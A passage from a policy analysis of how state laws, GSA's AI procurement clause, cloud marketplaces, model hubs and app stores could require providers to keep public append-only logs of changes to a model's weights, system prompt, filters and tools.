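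A law can cover every provider in a market, but all three of these laws leave out many of the companies that run AI services. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a company that only hosts, licenses or builds on someone else's model is not a frontier developer in New York. If Lark ran on a licensed model, Lark's provider could rewrite the prompt every day without having to report the changes to the state.

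### Federal attempts to override the states

In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against what his administration regards as burdensome state regulation of AI. According to Mondaq's *New York Laws "RAISE" The Bar In Addressing AI Safety*, the order directed the Department of Justice to create an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state laws under the Constitution's protections for free speech and interstate commerce. Under the order, states with onerous rules could also lose federal money. Unlike an act of Congress, an executive order cannot override a state law. Soon after New York passed the RAISE Act, the consultancy ML Strategies reported no public sign that the task force had begun enforcement.

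A logging rule would invite both kinds of challenge. It would raise the free-speech question by compelling companies to publish something, and one state's rule would in practice govern a service offered nationwide. xAI has already sued over AB 2013, a separate California law requiring developers to publish information about their training data. California's legislature seems to have anticipated conflict with the federal government, because SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. A federal contract that required secrecy about a model's configuration could therefore override a logging duty added to SB 53, at least for the service the contract covered.

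Congress could pass a statute that requires logs nationwide, or one that bars states from requiring them and puts nothing similar in place. Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026) reports that the November 2026 elections produced congressional majorities that promise federal legislation on AI. The administration's rules for frontier models were voluntary as of July 2026, according to Mondaq's article on the Illinois law.

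### What a logging rule would have to specify

None of these laws requires a public append-only log, but each contains parts a legislature could reuse, such as the EU's demand for system prompts, New York's power to add publication duties and Illinois's audits. To turn these parts into a logging rule, lawmakers would have to decide at least the following.

- Who has to log. The duty should fall on whoever controls the live configuration. For a service built on a licensed model, this could mean that the developer logs changes to the weights while the company that runs the service logs the prompt, the filters and the tools.
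- Which changes need an entry. A phrase such as "substantially modified" leaves the choice to the provider. A fixed list covering the model, its numerical precision, the system prompt, filters, tools and routing would be easier to enforce. It would also have to cover experiments, since a provider that tries two prompts on different groups of users is running two configurations at once.
- Which versions of the service count. Chan's interpretation of Measure 7.1 offers a model: the website, the mobile apps and the API would each have their own entries.
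- What the public sees. If entries contain only hashes, the provider must keep the original documents, or an investigator will have nothing to compare them with. California and New York already make developers keep the unredacted versions of published documents for five years, and the same duty could cover hashed prompts.
- When the entry is due. The EU requires the paperwork for a deliberate material change to be finished before release. For a log, an automated entry made at the moment of release would be more practical, with a short grace period for urgent security fixes. A deadline of five business days would let an edit made on a Friday night disappear by Monday without ever having been due for disclosure.
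- Where the entry goes. The state laws tell developers to publish reports on their own websites, where a company can replace yesterday's page with today's. A rule would need to name acceptable logs, have someone other than the provider hold copies of their checkpoints, and allow a regulator to disqualify a log that misbehaves, as Google did with Venafi's.
- What counts as one violation.

How violations are counted could matter more than the size of the fine. California can seek up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53. New York can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A company with revenue of $10 billion a year takes in $1 million in less than an hour, so a single maximum fine would have little effect on it. But if each missing entry were a separate violation, a provider that left out 100 changes could owe New York up to $298 million, about as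 much as the EU could fine the same company under its ceiling of 3% of turnover. A court would have to accept that trivial edits deserved such a sum, which is another reason for a legislature to specify which changes matter.

### How long enforcement takes

Legislatures have put rules into effect nearly as quickly as Google, which took almost two years to enforce its general logging requirement after announcing it. California's SB 53 took effect about three months after the governor signed it in September 2025. Illinois signed its law in July 2026, but the main duties start 18 months later. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and negotiations with the governor continued until she signed the final amendment in March 2026, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, more than 18 months after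 it first passed.

The larger difference after the start date is that Chrome's check was automatic, so nobody had to discover an offence. An attorney general has to learn of a missing entry, collect evidence and bring a civil case, while the service keeps running. In New York and California only the Attorney General can seek these penalties, and the RAISE Act gives private citizens no right to sue over violations. A customer who caught an unlogged change could complain to the state but could not enforce the rule.

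Employees may be the best source of such evidence. SB 53 forbids developers to retaliate against safety staff who report violations, and general Californian law still protects other workers who do so. Legal 500's *NYAG's New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026) reports that in September 2026 New York's Attorney General, Letitia James, urged people in the industry to report dangerous and potentially illegal activity. It also reports that states have sued AI companies over harmful chatbot conversations mostly under ordinary consumer protection law. Those cases begin with an injured user, but few people would notice a hash missing from a log, and fewer could show that it had harmed them.

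New York is building the most specialised enforcement staff of the three states. On 17 November 2026 James announced an AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency (ASSET) Unit to lead enforcement of the RAISE Act and give technical help to investigations across her office. Legal 500 believes it is the first state enforcement team in the country devoted solely to AI. The state has also founded a research centre at Binghamton University to evaluate advanced AI systems independently and help review companies' safety frameworks. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) puts the centre's backing at $55 million. Staff with that expertise could inspect a provider's servers or test its attestation, which an ordinary consumer protection lawyer could not do.

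The work had barely begun by late November, six weeks before the law was due to take effect, and the ASSET Unit was still hiring attorneys. Large developers had until 1 January to register through a new state portal. The Paypers reports that a spokesperson declined to explain how the state would act against a company that did not register.

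## The case for government and corporate buyers

Before paying for an AI service, a buyer can require logging in the contract and refuse to sign if the provider won't agree. It doesn't have to wait for a legislature to define an offence or for an attorney general to discover one. If the provider later stops logging, the buyer can end the contract. Buyers also have a practical reason to care, since an unannounced change to the service can disrupt their staff's work the same afternoon.

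The best-documented buyer is the United States government, whose General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that other agencies can buy from. MeriTalk's *GSA Plans Refresh of Major GWACs by End of January* reports more than $51.5 billion in sales in the 2024 fiscal year through GSA's Multiple Award Schedule, a programme of pre-approved vendors. FedScoop's *Anthropic, Google and OpenAI land GSA contract for governmentwide use* reports that GSA added Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT products to the Schedule in August 2025, which also let state and local governments buy them. The sales figure covers everything on the Schedule, so it does not show how much a large AI provider would lose by leaving it.

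When GSA changes its standard terms, it sends Schedule vendors a "mass modification" to accept. *The GSA AI Clause Clock Is About to Start* (National Law Review, spring 2026) warned vendors that they would have 60 days to accept a coming AI clause, that contracting officers rarely grant exceptions, and that GSA could decline to extend the contracts of companies that refused. GSA can also write new terms faster than most legislatures can pass a law. It showed industry a first draft of the AI clause on 6 March 2026, and the final clause took effect on 19 October. That was less than half the time New York needed for the RAISE Act.

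Neither of the two main federal texts on buying AI requires a public configuration log, so the case for buyers as enforcers depends on whether the duties in those texts could be extended to include one.

### What agencies must ask vendors

The White House's budget director, Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, told agencies how to carry out an executive order against ideological bias in the language models they buy. The order requires models to be truthful and politically neutral. Under the memorandum, known as M-26-04, agencies judge this mainly from the vendor's documents. Every request for bids issued after 11 December 2025 must ask for at least four things:

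- an acceptable use policy
- a model, system or data card, which summarises matters such as training, known risks and test scores
- guides for users
- a way for users to report outputs that break the neutrality rules.

A vendor could supply all four with its bid and change the system prompt the next day without making any of them false.

Under the memorandum, agencies that want more information may also ask for system prompts, the types of output that filters block and the results of bias tests. If the vendor did not develop the model, they may ask what it has added, including its own prompts, classifiers and fine-tuning. That request would cover Lark's provider even if Lark ran on a licensed model, whereas New York's law would not. But agencies don't have to ask, and their requests should concern truthfulness and neutrality. They should also avoid, where practicable, demanding sensitive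 technical data such as model weights. Only a footnote covers later changes. Under it, agencies should consider requiring updated disclosures when a vendor adds new features or components.

Under the memorandum, agencies should state in the contract that the disclosure requirements are material to eligibility and payment, so that they can terminate for default if the vendor refuses to fix a problem. An agency could say the same of a logging requirement.

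The memorandum's rules expire two years after its date, about three weeks before the main duties of Illinois's AI law begin, unless the budget director decides otherwise. The memorandum also exempts national security systems, although it encourages agencies to follow it for those systems too, and it does not require agencies to apply it to models they obtain under a free open-source licence.

### How GSA's clause changed

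GSA's clause deals more directly with changes to a running service. GSA published the first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), in March, a revised draft on 17 June, and the final text on 28 September. The table compares the parts that matter most for logging.

| | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts covered | Those in which the contractor supplies or uses AI | Those in which a language model processes government data, with exceptions | Purchases in which a language model is a material feature and directly receives or produces government data |
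| Notice before a planned change | 30 days, for a new AI supplier or a change to the AI systems the contractor has declared | 30 days, for any material change, including a new or altered model | 30 days, for a material change such as a new model |
| Notice of a change that materially weakens safeguards or increases bias | 7 days after the contractor identifies it | 7 days after the contractor identifies it | 7 days, if the change is itself material |
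| Access to a successor model | Reasonable effort to offer it alongside the old model for 30 days (major versions) or 15 days (minor versions) | Reasonable efforts | Best efforts, when an outside provider retires the old model |
| Government tests of the system | At any time, using benchmarks it need not reveal | The same, except that it must reveal benchmarks behind a penalty for bias | Government keeps the right to run automated tests |
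| Suspension of use | Until the contractor resolves the problem | The same | At any time |
| Contractor's liability for shutdown costs if it breaks the bias rules | No cap | Cap set by the contracting officer | No more than 25% of the affected order |

The duties to give notice, offer a successor model and allow tests all survived in some form. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) lists the notice and testing duties among those that carried over from March to June. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* quotes the final clause as requiring notice of any "material change that materially increases" bias, weakens safeguards or degrades performance. The contractor can therefore argue that it had nothing to report because either the change or its effect was small.

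When the contractor gives notice, the two drafts required it to describe the change, its purpose, how the contractor evaluated it and any new limitations. A log entry would record the date and text of an edit but not this explanation, so an agency would want both the notice and the log.

GSA's clause may cover some edits that the EU's Code of Practice would miss, such as the travel-insurance sentence in Lark's prompt. Both drafts of the clause let the government ask for documents on a model's known biases, and both count advertising and endorsements as biases. On that reading, the sentence would increase bias, and the provider would probably have to tell the government about it.

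The right to run tests lets the government look for unreported changes. The March draft allowed it to test the live system at any time and required the contractor to provide tools for running the government's benchmarks automatically. An agency that ran the same questions every week could notice a sharp change in the answers and ask the vendor to explain it. But such tests are much better at catching broad changes than narrow ones. For example, a benchmark of political neutrality would not include a question about travel insurance. If the provider also had to log its changes, the agency could check whether a shift in the answers followed a new entry. If it found no entry, it could ask the vendor why the answers had shifted without a logged change.

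The final clause may also make it easier to connect a log to the agency's software. MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* reports that when a model works through several steps, such as searching documents before answering, the vendor must supply a summary of the recorded steps through an API and an audit trail. A provider could include the hash of its latest log entry in that trail, and the agency's software could look up the hash in the public log before relying on an answer. This would be similar to a server sending SCTs to a browser. The agency would still need remote attestation to know that the logged configuration was the one running.

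### What the industry resisted

Vendors objected most strongly to answering for models they do not control. Many companies that sell AI to the government integrate another company's model into their own products, and the June draft made these contractors responsible for giving notice of changes to that model. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of government suppliers, replied in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that these contractors often learn of a change only if the model's developer publishes release notes, and cannot force the developer to warn them. It asked GSA to limit the duty to changes that a contractor knew about or could reasonably discover from the developer's disclosures. BSA, a software industry group, also asked GSA to revise the notice requirements, and the contractors' association PSC (2026) asked it to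 phase the clause in.

GSA accepted part of the argument. According to Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026), a contractor whose outside provider retires a model now has five business days after the provider's announcement to report it. The final clause also binds fewer subcontractors. The June draft assigned duties to companies according to their role in supplying the model, whereas the final clause passes duties down only to subcontractors that handle government data, a change Nvidia had argued for over the summer. A logging requirement could work within that limit, because the company that runs the live service, and so controls its prompt and filters, would normally also receive the government's data.

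GSA's clause still overrides the contractor's commercial agreements, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026). If GSA added a logging duty, a vendor could not use its standard terms of service to avoid it.

The government's freedom to refuse also carries a risk of political refusals that Chrome's check did not. Chrome rejected certificates that lacked valid SCTs, which any CA could test for in advance. GSA can test models for "unsolicited ideological content", a phrase that troubled Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. She told FedScoop, in *'Hallelujah': Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*, that officials might label content ideological to avoid working with a company. The final clause drops most of the earlier language on neutrality and asks vendors for reasonable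 efforts towards accuracy and objectivity, but the government may still suspend a model at any time. A missing log entry would be a far less political reason for refusal, because a vendor and an agency could agree on whether the entry was there even if they disagreed about everything else.

GSA issued the clause as a class deviation, which changes its purchasing rules without the usual formal rulemaking. *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* (Koses, 2026) explains that such a deviation stays in force until GSA rescinds it or writes it into the regulations, and that the public will be able to comment during the formal rulemaking. The clause now applies to new GSA solicitations, and the agency plans to extend it to Schedule contracts through updates and mass modifications. GSA could add a logging requirement the same way, and a later administration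 could remove it just as easily.

### What private buyers can get

A bank or hospital that builds a product on someone else's model has much the same problem as a federal agency. It tests the model, approves it and then needs it to stay the same until the next test. The simplest protection is to pin a fixed snapshot of the model, where the provider offers one. Pinning gives the customer time to test a successor before switching, provided the provider announces in advance when it will retire the old snapshot.

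Companies seldom publish their contracts with AI providers, so it is hard to tell how many require anything beyond this. The best evidence is indirect and comes from the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, which told GSA that the major model providers sell under standard, non-negotiable terms and do not sign individual statements of compliance for customers. The association's members wanted GSA to ease their obligations, so they had a reason to stress how little influence they had. But they include large companies that sell to the government, and if they cannot obtain special terms, a regional hospital is unlikely to do better.

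Private buyers also have less reason than a government to insist that the record be public. A bank that has pinned its model and receives notice of changes has most of what it needs for its own testing. A log would let it check that the pinned name still points to the same files, but the provider could give it a hash privately for that. The bank gains little when other people's chatbots become easier to audit, and it might prefer that its rivals not learn about changes as soon as it does. If companies negotiate only for themselves, they will probably get private notices instead of a public record.

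Buyers could make public logging worth requesting by using the same wording. Under Vought's memorandum, GSA will put sample terms on AI transparency in a repository for agencies to share. If GSA wrote a logging term, states, universities and companies could copy it from there, and providers would then face one standard request.

The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement suggested another way to reduce the number of negotiations. It asked GSA to agree government terms with the leading model companies and publish a list of accepted ones, so that each contractor would not have to negotiate alone. Such a list could also work much like Chrome's list of recognised logs. GSA could make logging a condition of joining it, and the hundreds of companies that build on listed models would not have to do anything. A provider that left the list would lose sales through those companies as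 well as its own government contracts.

### From a private notice to a public entry

Suppose a federal agency buys Lark through a reseller, and Lark's provider adds the travel-insurance sentence on 17 March. The reseller sees no announcement, and identifies the change, which materially increases bias, only when it investigates a user's complaint in May. It then has seven days to write to the agency's contracting officer, who has the letter by June. The officer has no way to tell whether this was the provider's first such edit or its fifth. An agency that bought Lark from another reseller may not have heard about the edit, and the public doesn't know about it.

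If the provider had been required to log its changes, entry 42 would have appeared at 14:20 on 17 March. The reseller's software could have detected it within minutes and queried the provider about the change. A log would therefore answer much of the industry's objection, because contractors could discover changes that model providers do not announce to them.

GSA has already recognised part of the problem. In June it asked the public whether the clause dealt adequately with foreign ownership, in cases where "changes to the LLM could covertly affect Government Data, outputs, or decisions", as Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) records. The suppliers' association answered only that GSA should clarify how foreign contributions to open-source models would count. An American provider could make a covert change just as easily, and a sentence such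 as this one would cover both:

> The Contractor must ensure that a public append-only log run by an independent party contains a dated hash of each new configuration before that configuration takes effect. This requirement covers any change to the provider's own model, numerical precision, system prompt, filters, tools or routing, both in the service delivered to the Government and in any chat service that the provider offers the public.

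The sentence replaces the contractor's judgment about what is material with a fixed list. It requires an independent operator because a provider that ran its own log could show different versions to different readers. It requires a hash, so it would fit the June draft's rule that contractors need not disclose source code, model weights or trade secrets. GSA would still want an exception for urgent repairs, and it could adapt the one in the June draft, which required a contractor that made an unplanned change or responded to a security emergency to give notice as soon as practicable.

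The words "the provider's own" limit the sentence to the provider's settings and exclude anything the agency adds, because the government has secrets too. Both drafts treated configurations built specially for the government as the government's confidential information. The final clause also defines "government usage context", which FedScoop describes as information that exists because the government used AI and that reveals how the government works or supports a material inference about its non-public activities. A public log showing that an agency rewrote its instructions to a model every night for a week might support such an inference, even if every entry were a hash.

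An agency could enforce this requirement with little technical expertise. Its contracting officer could ask for an inclusion proof with each invoice and withhold renewal if the proofs stopped arriving. An officer who suspected that an entry was false would need more evidence, such as attestation from the server or the provider's deployment records. The March and June drafts let the government request any information it needed to monitor the model's performance and risks, which would have supported a request for those records.

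### Whether consumers would benefit

Without the words about chat services for the public, buyers would probably secure a stable, documented service for themselves while providers could still change the consumer version overnight. The existing terms already focus on the buyer's own service. GSA's March draft allowed the government to test a system "as deployed and configured for government users", and it promised access to successor models only for models in use under the contract.

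Consumers would still gain something from a log of the parts both services share. Training a separate model for the government is expensive, and the suppliers' association warned GSA against any reading of the June draft that would force vendors to maintain one. If the government and the public use the same weights, a log entry about a change to them informs both. But a provider can give each service a different system prompt at almost no cost, as xAI does with Grok. A log limited to the government's version would therefore help consumers least with prompt edits like the one that caused trouble for Grok in 2025.

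Members of the public who use a government chatbot are in a better position, because the agency's log would cover the service they use. Vought's memorandum suggests that agencies may need additional documents for public-facing models, which would give them a reason to ask for a log for those models first.

The wording that covers consumer chat services would meet the most resistance. A provider could fairly ask why an agency should dictate terms for a product it isn't buying. GSA's best answer is that outsiders would examine the public service at no cost to the government, and their findings about shared weights or filters would help GSA judge its own version. But GSA has just narrowed its clause so that duties apply only where government data is involved, and consumer apps hold none. It would probably drop the consumer wording after the first round of comments, and a private company negotiating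 against a provider's standard terms would have little hope of getting it accepted.

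## The case for cloud marketplaces and model aggregators

A regional hospital cannot make a large AI developer change its standard contract, but its cloud supplier might be able to. Amazon Web Services (AWS) runs a marketplace for AI models called Bedrock, and Microsoft runs one called Foundry, which it says offers over 1,900 models. If both required a configuration log entry beside each listing, every customer could check it without negotiating, and each developer would face demands from two marketplaces instead of thousands of customers.

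Neither company requires this. The case for thinking they could rests on the conditions their marketplaces already enforce.

### How a marketplace refuses a request

Bedrock already blocks some requests automatically because of a provider's policy. Anthropic normally lets customers use Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, two of its most capable models, only if human reviewers can inspect what they send and receive. AWS's *Data retention* explains that a Bedrock customer must therefore choose a setting that lets AWS keep this content for up to 30 days and review it. For each request, Bedrock checks whether the model accepts the customer's setting. If the setting is too strict, Bedrock returns an error and can show the model as "unavailable", with the reason.

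A logging check could work the same way. Bedrock's record of the model would include the hash of the model's current configuration and an inclusion proof for the matching log entry. If the proof were missing or invalid, Bedrock would make the model unavailable. AWS would need to verify each proof only once, when the configuration changed, and could then look up the result for each request, as it does with retention settings.

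Customers could also refuse unlogged models themselves. Bedrock lets a company's administrators forbid particular retention settings company-wide, and a company that forbids human review makes Fable 5.1 unavailable to all its staff. If each listing had a logging field, a bank could use a similar rule to block every unlogged model, and AWS would only have to publish the field. That would cost AWS much less than delisting a provider. But each company would have to write its own rule, and the history of key pinning suggests that few would bother.

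Marketplaces also have a penalty between a label and a ban. AWS's *Model lifecycle* describes a "Legacy" stage for Bedrock models awaiting retirement, in which new customers cannot adopt the model and existing ones can generally keep using it until the retirement date. Foundry has a similar stage. A marketplace could treat an unlogged model the same way, so the provider would lose new customers but existing customers' software would not immediately break. Chrome exempted older certificates from its logging requirement for much the same reason.

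### Who runs the model

What a marketplace could log from its own knowledge depends on who runs the model, which can differ even for the same model. The last column of this table is inferred from each arrangement.

| Route | Who runs the model | What the cloud company could log itself |
|---|---|---|
| Claude in Bedrock | AWS | The files Anthropic delivers, and AWS's own software and filters |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | Almost nothing, since AWS handles only sign-in and billing |
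| OpenAI models in Foundry | Microsoft | The model version, and Microsoft's own software and filters |
| Claude in Foundry, on Microsoft's infrastructure | Anthropic | Little without Anthropic's help |
| Claude in Foundry, on Anthropic's infrastructure | Anthropic | Almost nothing |

Of these, Bedrock gives the cloud company the strongest position. According to AWS's *Data protection*, a provider delivers its model to AWS, which copies the provider's software into accounts that the Bedrock team owns and the provider cannot enter. Anthropic's *Claude in Amazon Bedrock (bedrock-mantle)* confirms that Anthropic's staff have no access to the machines that run Claude there. To alter one of these models, an Anthropic employee would have to get AWS to install new files. AWS could hash and log every delivery, so nobody would have to rely on Anthropic's word for when the model changed. This separation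 between Anthropic and AWS resembles the one between CAs and browsers.

Hashing the files would not require AWS to read anyone's conversations. In *Claude Opus 4.7 is now available in Amazon Bedrock* (2026), AWS promises that neither its own operators nor Anthropic's will see customers' prompts and responses. Under that promise, AWS could not spot a change by reading customers' answers, but it could still send the model its own test questions.

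The weakness of this arrangement is that AWS makes changes too. It runs the servers, so it could alter the serving software or reduce the model's numerical precision. It also offers filters that customers can place around a model. AWS's *Document history for the Amazon Bedrock User Guide* records that in November 2025 AWS upgraded these filters to handle computer code better, without customers having to change their settings. A filter could therefore have started blocking different requests even though the customer had changed nothing. AWS announced the upgrade in a dated list, but the list is on its own website, where it can revise old entries. If AWS logged such changes itself, it would be enforcing the rule on itself, so customers would still need attestation or an outside auditor to check its claims.

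Microsoft Foundry adds filters for hateful, sexual and violent content to the language models it serves through an API, and customers can switch the filters off. A public log could record the version of the default filters, but listing every customer's choices would reveal how each one uses the service.

Marketplace logs have a more serious gap when the AI service is itself a customer. Suppose Lark's provider rents its model through Bedrock. AWS could log the model, but the travel-insurance sentence would be in the system prompt that Lark's provider sends with each request, and AWS treats that prompt as a customer's private data. The marketplace log would show no change on 17 March. To cover the edit, AWS would have to require logging from the businesses that use Bedrock as well as those that supply it, and the businesses that use it are far more numerous and pay AWS directly.

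### What customers learn from a listing

AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1*, the model's listing on Bedrock, shows how far current disclosure falls short of a log entry. It gives the launch date, the earliest possible retirement date, the licence and the name that software must use to call the model. It also warns that classifiers block some requests about cybersecurity and the life sciences, and that the model refuses materially more often than earlier Claude models. But it gives no version number for the classifiers. If someone tightened them, the model might refuse much more of a security company's work, and AWS would not have to change the listing.

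Model names have also become less informative. Bedrock's name for Claude Opus 4.1 includes the date 20250805, while its name for Fable 5.1 is "anthropic.claude-fable-5-1", with no date. An undated name can still refer to one fixed set of weights, but as with DeepSeek's, a customer cannot tell from the name whether it does.

Both marketplaces give much more detail about model retirement. The table shows their general terms, and the Bedrock terms are those for models launched since 7 September 2026.

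| | Amazon Bedrock | Microsoft Foundry |
|---|---|---|
| Version names | Vary, and some have no date | Dated, such as gpt-4.1, version 2025-04-14 |
| Minimum time on the service | Set for each model where one applies | Usually 18 months after general release |
| Notice before retirement | Six months for most models, 45 days for others | At least 60 days, or 30 for previews |
| After retirement | Requests fail | Microsoft moves many deployments to a newer model, and requests to the rest fail |

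An automatic upgrade can produce the kind of change a log ought to record. On 31 March 2026, Microsoft retired two versions of GPT-4o and upgraded standard deployments of them to GPT-5.1. A business could choose to let its deployment fail instead, but if it had ignored Microsoft's emails, its app would have kept answering using a different model. The app's users had no reason to receive those emails.

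Microsoft makes a firmer promise about models that stay in service. It says that once a model leaves preview, "Weights and APIs are fixed" and security patches do not affect its outputs. Customers now have to trust Microsoft on this. A hash of the weights, logged on the day of release, would let an auditor check the promise later.

### Whose terms prevail

Marketplaces impose some terms of their own. AWS tells Bedrock customers to ignore the retirement dates that developers publish and go by the ones on its listings. But it made an exception for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, which follows OpenAI's retirement terms on Bedrock, including the exceptions for safety and compliance, and has no minimum availability date set by AWS. If AWS could not or did not want to hold OpenAI to a standard notice period, it may not hold OpenAI to a logging rule either.

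Many of the other conditions come from the developers. The review requirement that Bedrock enforces is Anthropic's. AWS (2026) describes Fable 5.1 as a "Covered Model", a category with extra policies on data, safety review and access that apply wherever Anthropic offers the model. On Foundry, Microsoft passes on xAI's acceptable use policy, and xAI may enforce it directly against Microsoft's customers. Outside developers also set the licence terms and prices for the models they offer on Foundry through Microsoft's API. So Bedrock's check is good evidence that a marketplace can refuse a request automatically, but much weaker evidence that a marketplace can make a leading developer do something.

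The developers' terms can still change. When Fable 5 reached Bedrock in June 2026, AWS warned customers that agreeing to data retention meant their data would leave AWS's security boundary. AWS now keeps the data inside that boundary and does the reviewing itself. This suits banks and hospitals that could not have accepted the old arrangement, so AWS may well have pressed for the change, although Anthropic also stood to gain their business. A logging rule would be harder to negotiate because the developer would have to do more work and give up some secrecy, and would gain few new customers unless buyers had started asking for logs.

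### Aggregators and open models

A model aggregator such as OpenRouter passes each customer's request to a company that runs the chosen model. Refusing hosts that fail to log would be easiest for models with published weights, because several hosts may offer the same model. If an aggregator dropped one host, it could send the request to another, and the customer might not notice. But an aggregator that dropped the only source of a popular closed model would lose the customers who came for it.

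Price competition also gives an aggregator's honest hosts a reason to want a logging rule. A host that runs the model at lower precision can charge less, and it will attract more requests if nothing on the page distinguishes its version. The aggregator could require each host to log the precision, the hash of the weights and any filter it had added. It could at first rank hosts without logs last, and later remove them. The logs would be routine and would describe somebody else's published model, so the hosts would have few secrets to protect.

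An aggregator would have trouble checking what hosts write in their logs, because it sees each request and answer but has no access to the host's servers. If a model's weights are open, the aggregator can run its own copy at full precision and compare a host's answers with that reference. Such tests need many queries, but an aggregator could spread the cost over all its customers, which a single business cannot do. A developer that wanted to protect its model's reputation could run the same comparison across every host. A consistent gap would justify asking the host for attestation, though it would not prove that the host had lied.

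### Signing models on public hubs

Hosts usually get open models from public hubs such as Hugging Face. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) proposes that publishers sign the models they upload and record the signatures in a public log, to protect users from tampered files and impostors. Researchers had already found 1,681 leaked access tokens for Hugging Face, which attackers could have used to upload malicious models under other people's names.

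The design uses Sigstore, a signing system for open-source software. The publisher logs in with an existing account, such as one from Google or Microsoft, and Sigstore issues a certificate that ties a temporary key to that identity. The certificate typically lasts about ten minutes, and the publisher has no long-term key to guard. The publisher uses the temporary key to sign a hash of the model and sends the signature to Sigstore's append-only log, Rekor, which returns an inclusion proof. The publisher posts this proof beside the model. Anyone who downloads the model can then check that the named publisher signed these files and that the signature is in the log.

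Hashing and signing a model's files takes little time for most models and a tolerable amount for the largest. On a server with 128 virtual processors, Meiklejohn and colleagues hashed and signed the 30-gigabyte files of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B in about 1.5 seconds. The largest version of Llama 3.1 has 2.3 terabytes of files and took 32 minutes. Almost all of that time went on reading and hashing the files, while the signature and log entry added about half a second. Hashing each model that a provider delivered to Bedrock would take AWS a similar amount of time.

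Making signing easy does not ensure that publishers do it. Hugging Face already let publishers sign their uploads with keys they managed themselves, but earlier studies found that fewer than 2% of its models used the option. The Python Package Index, the main public store of Python software, also saw little use of optional signatures and eventually dropped support for them. Maven Central, the equivalent for Java, requires a signature before it will publish a package. Meiklejohn and colleagues suggest that hubs could sign uploads by default and show a "verified" label on models whose signatures they have checked. A hub could go further and refuse unsigned models, as Maven Central does with packages. This would be easier for a hub than for a cloud company, because a publisher who wants an audience need only run one extra program.

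Even if every model were signed, the signatures would fill only part of one row in Lark's log. A signed weight file identifies the model as its publisher released it, but the signature does not cover the prompt, the filter, the tools or the routing. A host that compresses the weights after downloading them is no longer running the files the publisher signed. Meiklejohn and colleagues also acknowledge that a signature alone gives users no information about what a model does or how its publisher produced it. A host could still use the signed hash as a reference in its configuration log and state what it had changed. An auditor could then repeat the conversion to see whether the result matched.

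### Stakes in the providers, and routes around the marketplace

Amazon has invested in Anthropic and Microsoft in OpenAI, so each would profit from the success of a company it was policing. Microsoft also offers models it trained itself. A marketplace owner might excuse a partner's missing entries, or enforce the rule mainly against its partner's rivals. This conflict of interest matters less for logging than it would for safety, because outsiders can check whether a proof is valid and would notice if an unlogged model stayed on sale. Favouritism would more likely take the form of a published exception, like the one for GPT-6.1 Sol. Customers could see the exception, but that would not force AWS to withdraw it.

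Ownership may matter less than competition between the clouds. If AWS refused to sell an unlogged model that Microsoft still sold, some customers would move their work to Microsoft, as some Chrome users turned to other browsers. Neither company has Chrome's dominance, and an agreement between them to refuse the same providers might draw scrutiny from competition authorities. A regulator or a large buyer could remove this problem by asking every cloud for the same field.

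Providers can also bypass the marketplace, and one of the easiest ways is through Amazon's own storefront. A business can buy Claude Platform on AWS through its Amazon account and pay through its Amazon bill, but Anthropic runs the service. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS*, new models typically arrive there on the same day as on Anthropic's own API, while Bedrock follows its own release schedule. The platform also offers features that Claude on Bedrock lacks, such as running code in Anthropic's secure environment. If AWS required logging only on Bedrock, Anthropic could steer customers to the platform it runs. AWS could extend the rule to everything it bills for, but it would have to trust Anthropic's account of what the platform's logs contained.

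A provider that left a cloud-run service to avoid a log would risk losing customers, some of whom could not follow it. AWS warns that its compliance certifications and audit reports do not cover Claude Platform on AWS, and directs organisations that need them, for example to handle American medical records or sensitive government data, to Bedrock. Some European customers have a similar preference. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on Azure, its cloud, but Anthropic runs Claude there. InfoQ (2026) quotes Gregor Beuster, an engineer, who expects this to "ruffle some feathers in German enterprise" and finds OpenAI's models on Azure much easier to get approved. These customers already care who operates the model, so they are the most likely to value a log.

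Marketplaces have no such leverage over consumer apps. Someone who opens the ChatGPT or Claude app is using the provider's own service, so neither Bedrock nor Foundry can refuse the connection. The 2025 edit to Grok's prompt reached the public through a chatbot that xAI ran itself, and a logging rule for cloud marketplaces would not have covered it.

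## The case for app stores and device makers

Apple and Google make the operating systems on most phones and run the main app stores, so they could enforce logging for chatbot apps at two points. Their stores could reject apps whose providers keep no configuration log, and their operating systems could require proof of logging each time an app connects. Either rule would cover the consumer services that cloud marketplaces miss, including chatbots such as Grok that developers run themselves.

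The phone is the candidate most like a browser. It runs code that the AI provider did not write, and Apple's devices already refuse to connect to servers with unlogged certificates. Apple also decides which certificate logs count. It monitors each newly admitted log for a period and can reject any log at its discretion. When it retires a log, the promises that log signed before the retirement date can still count. A rule for AI services would need a similar programme.

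Apple has also built a check of this kind for AI servers, although so far it applies the check to its own service.

### How an iPhone checks Apple's AI servers

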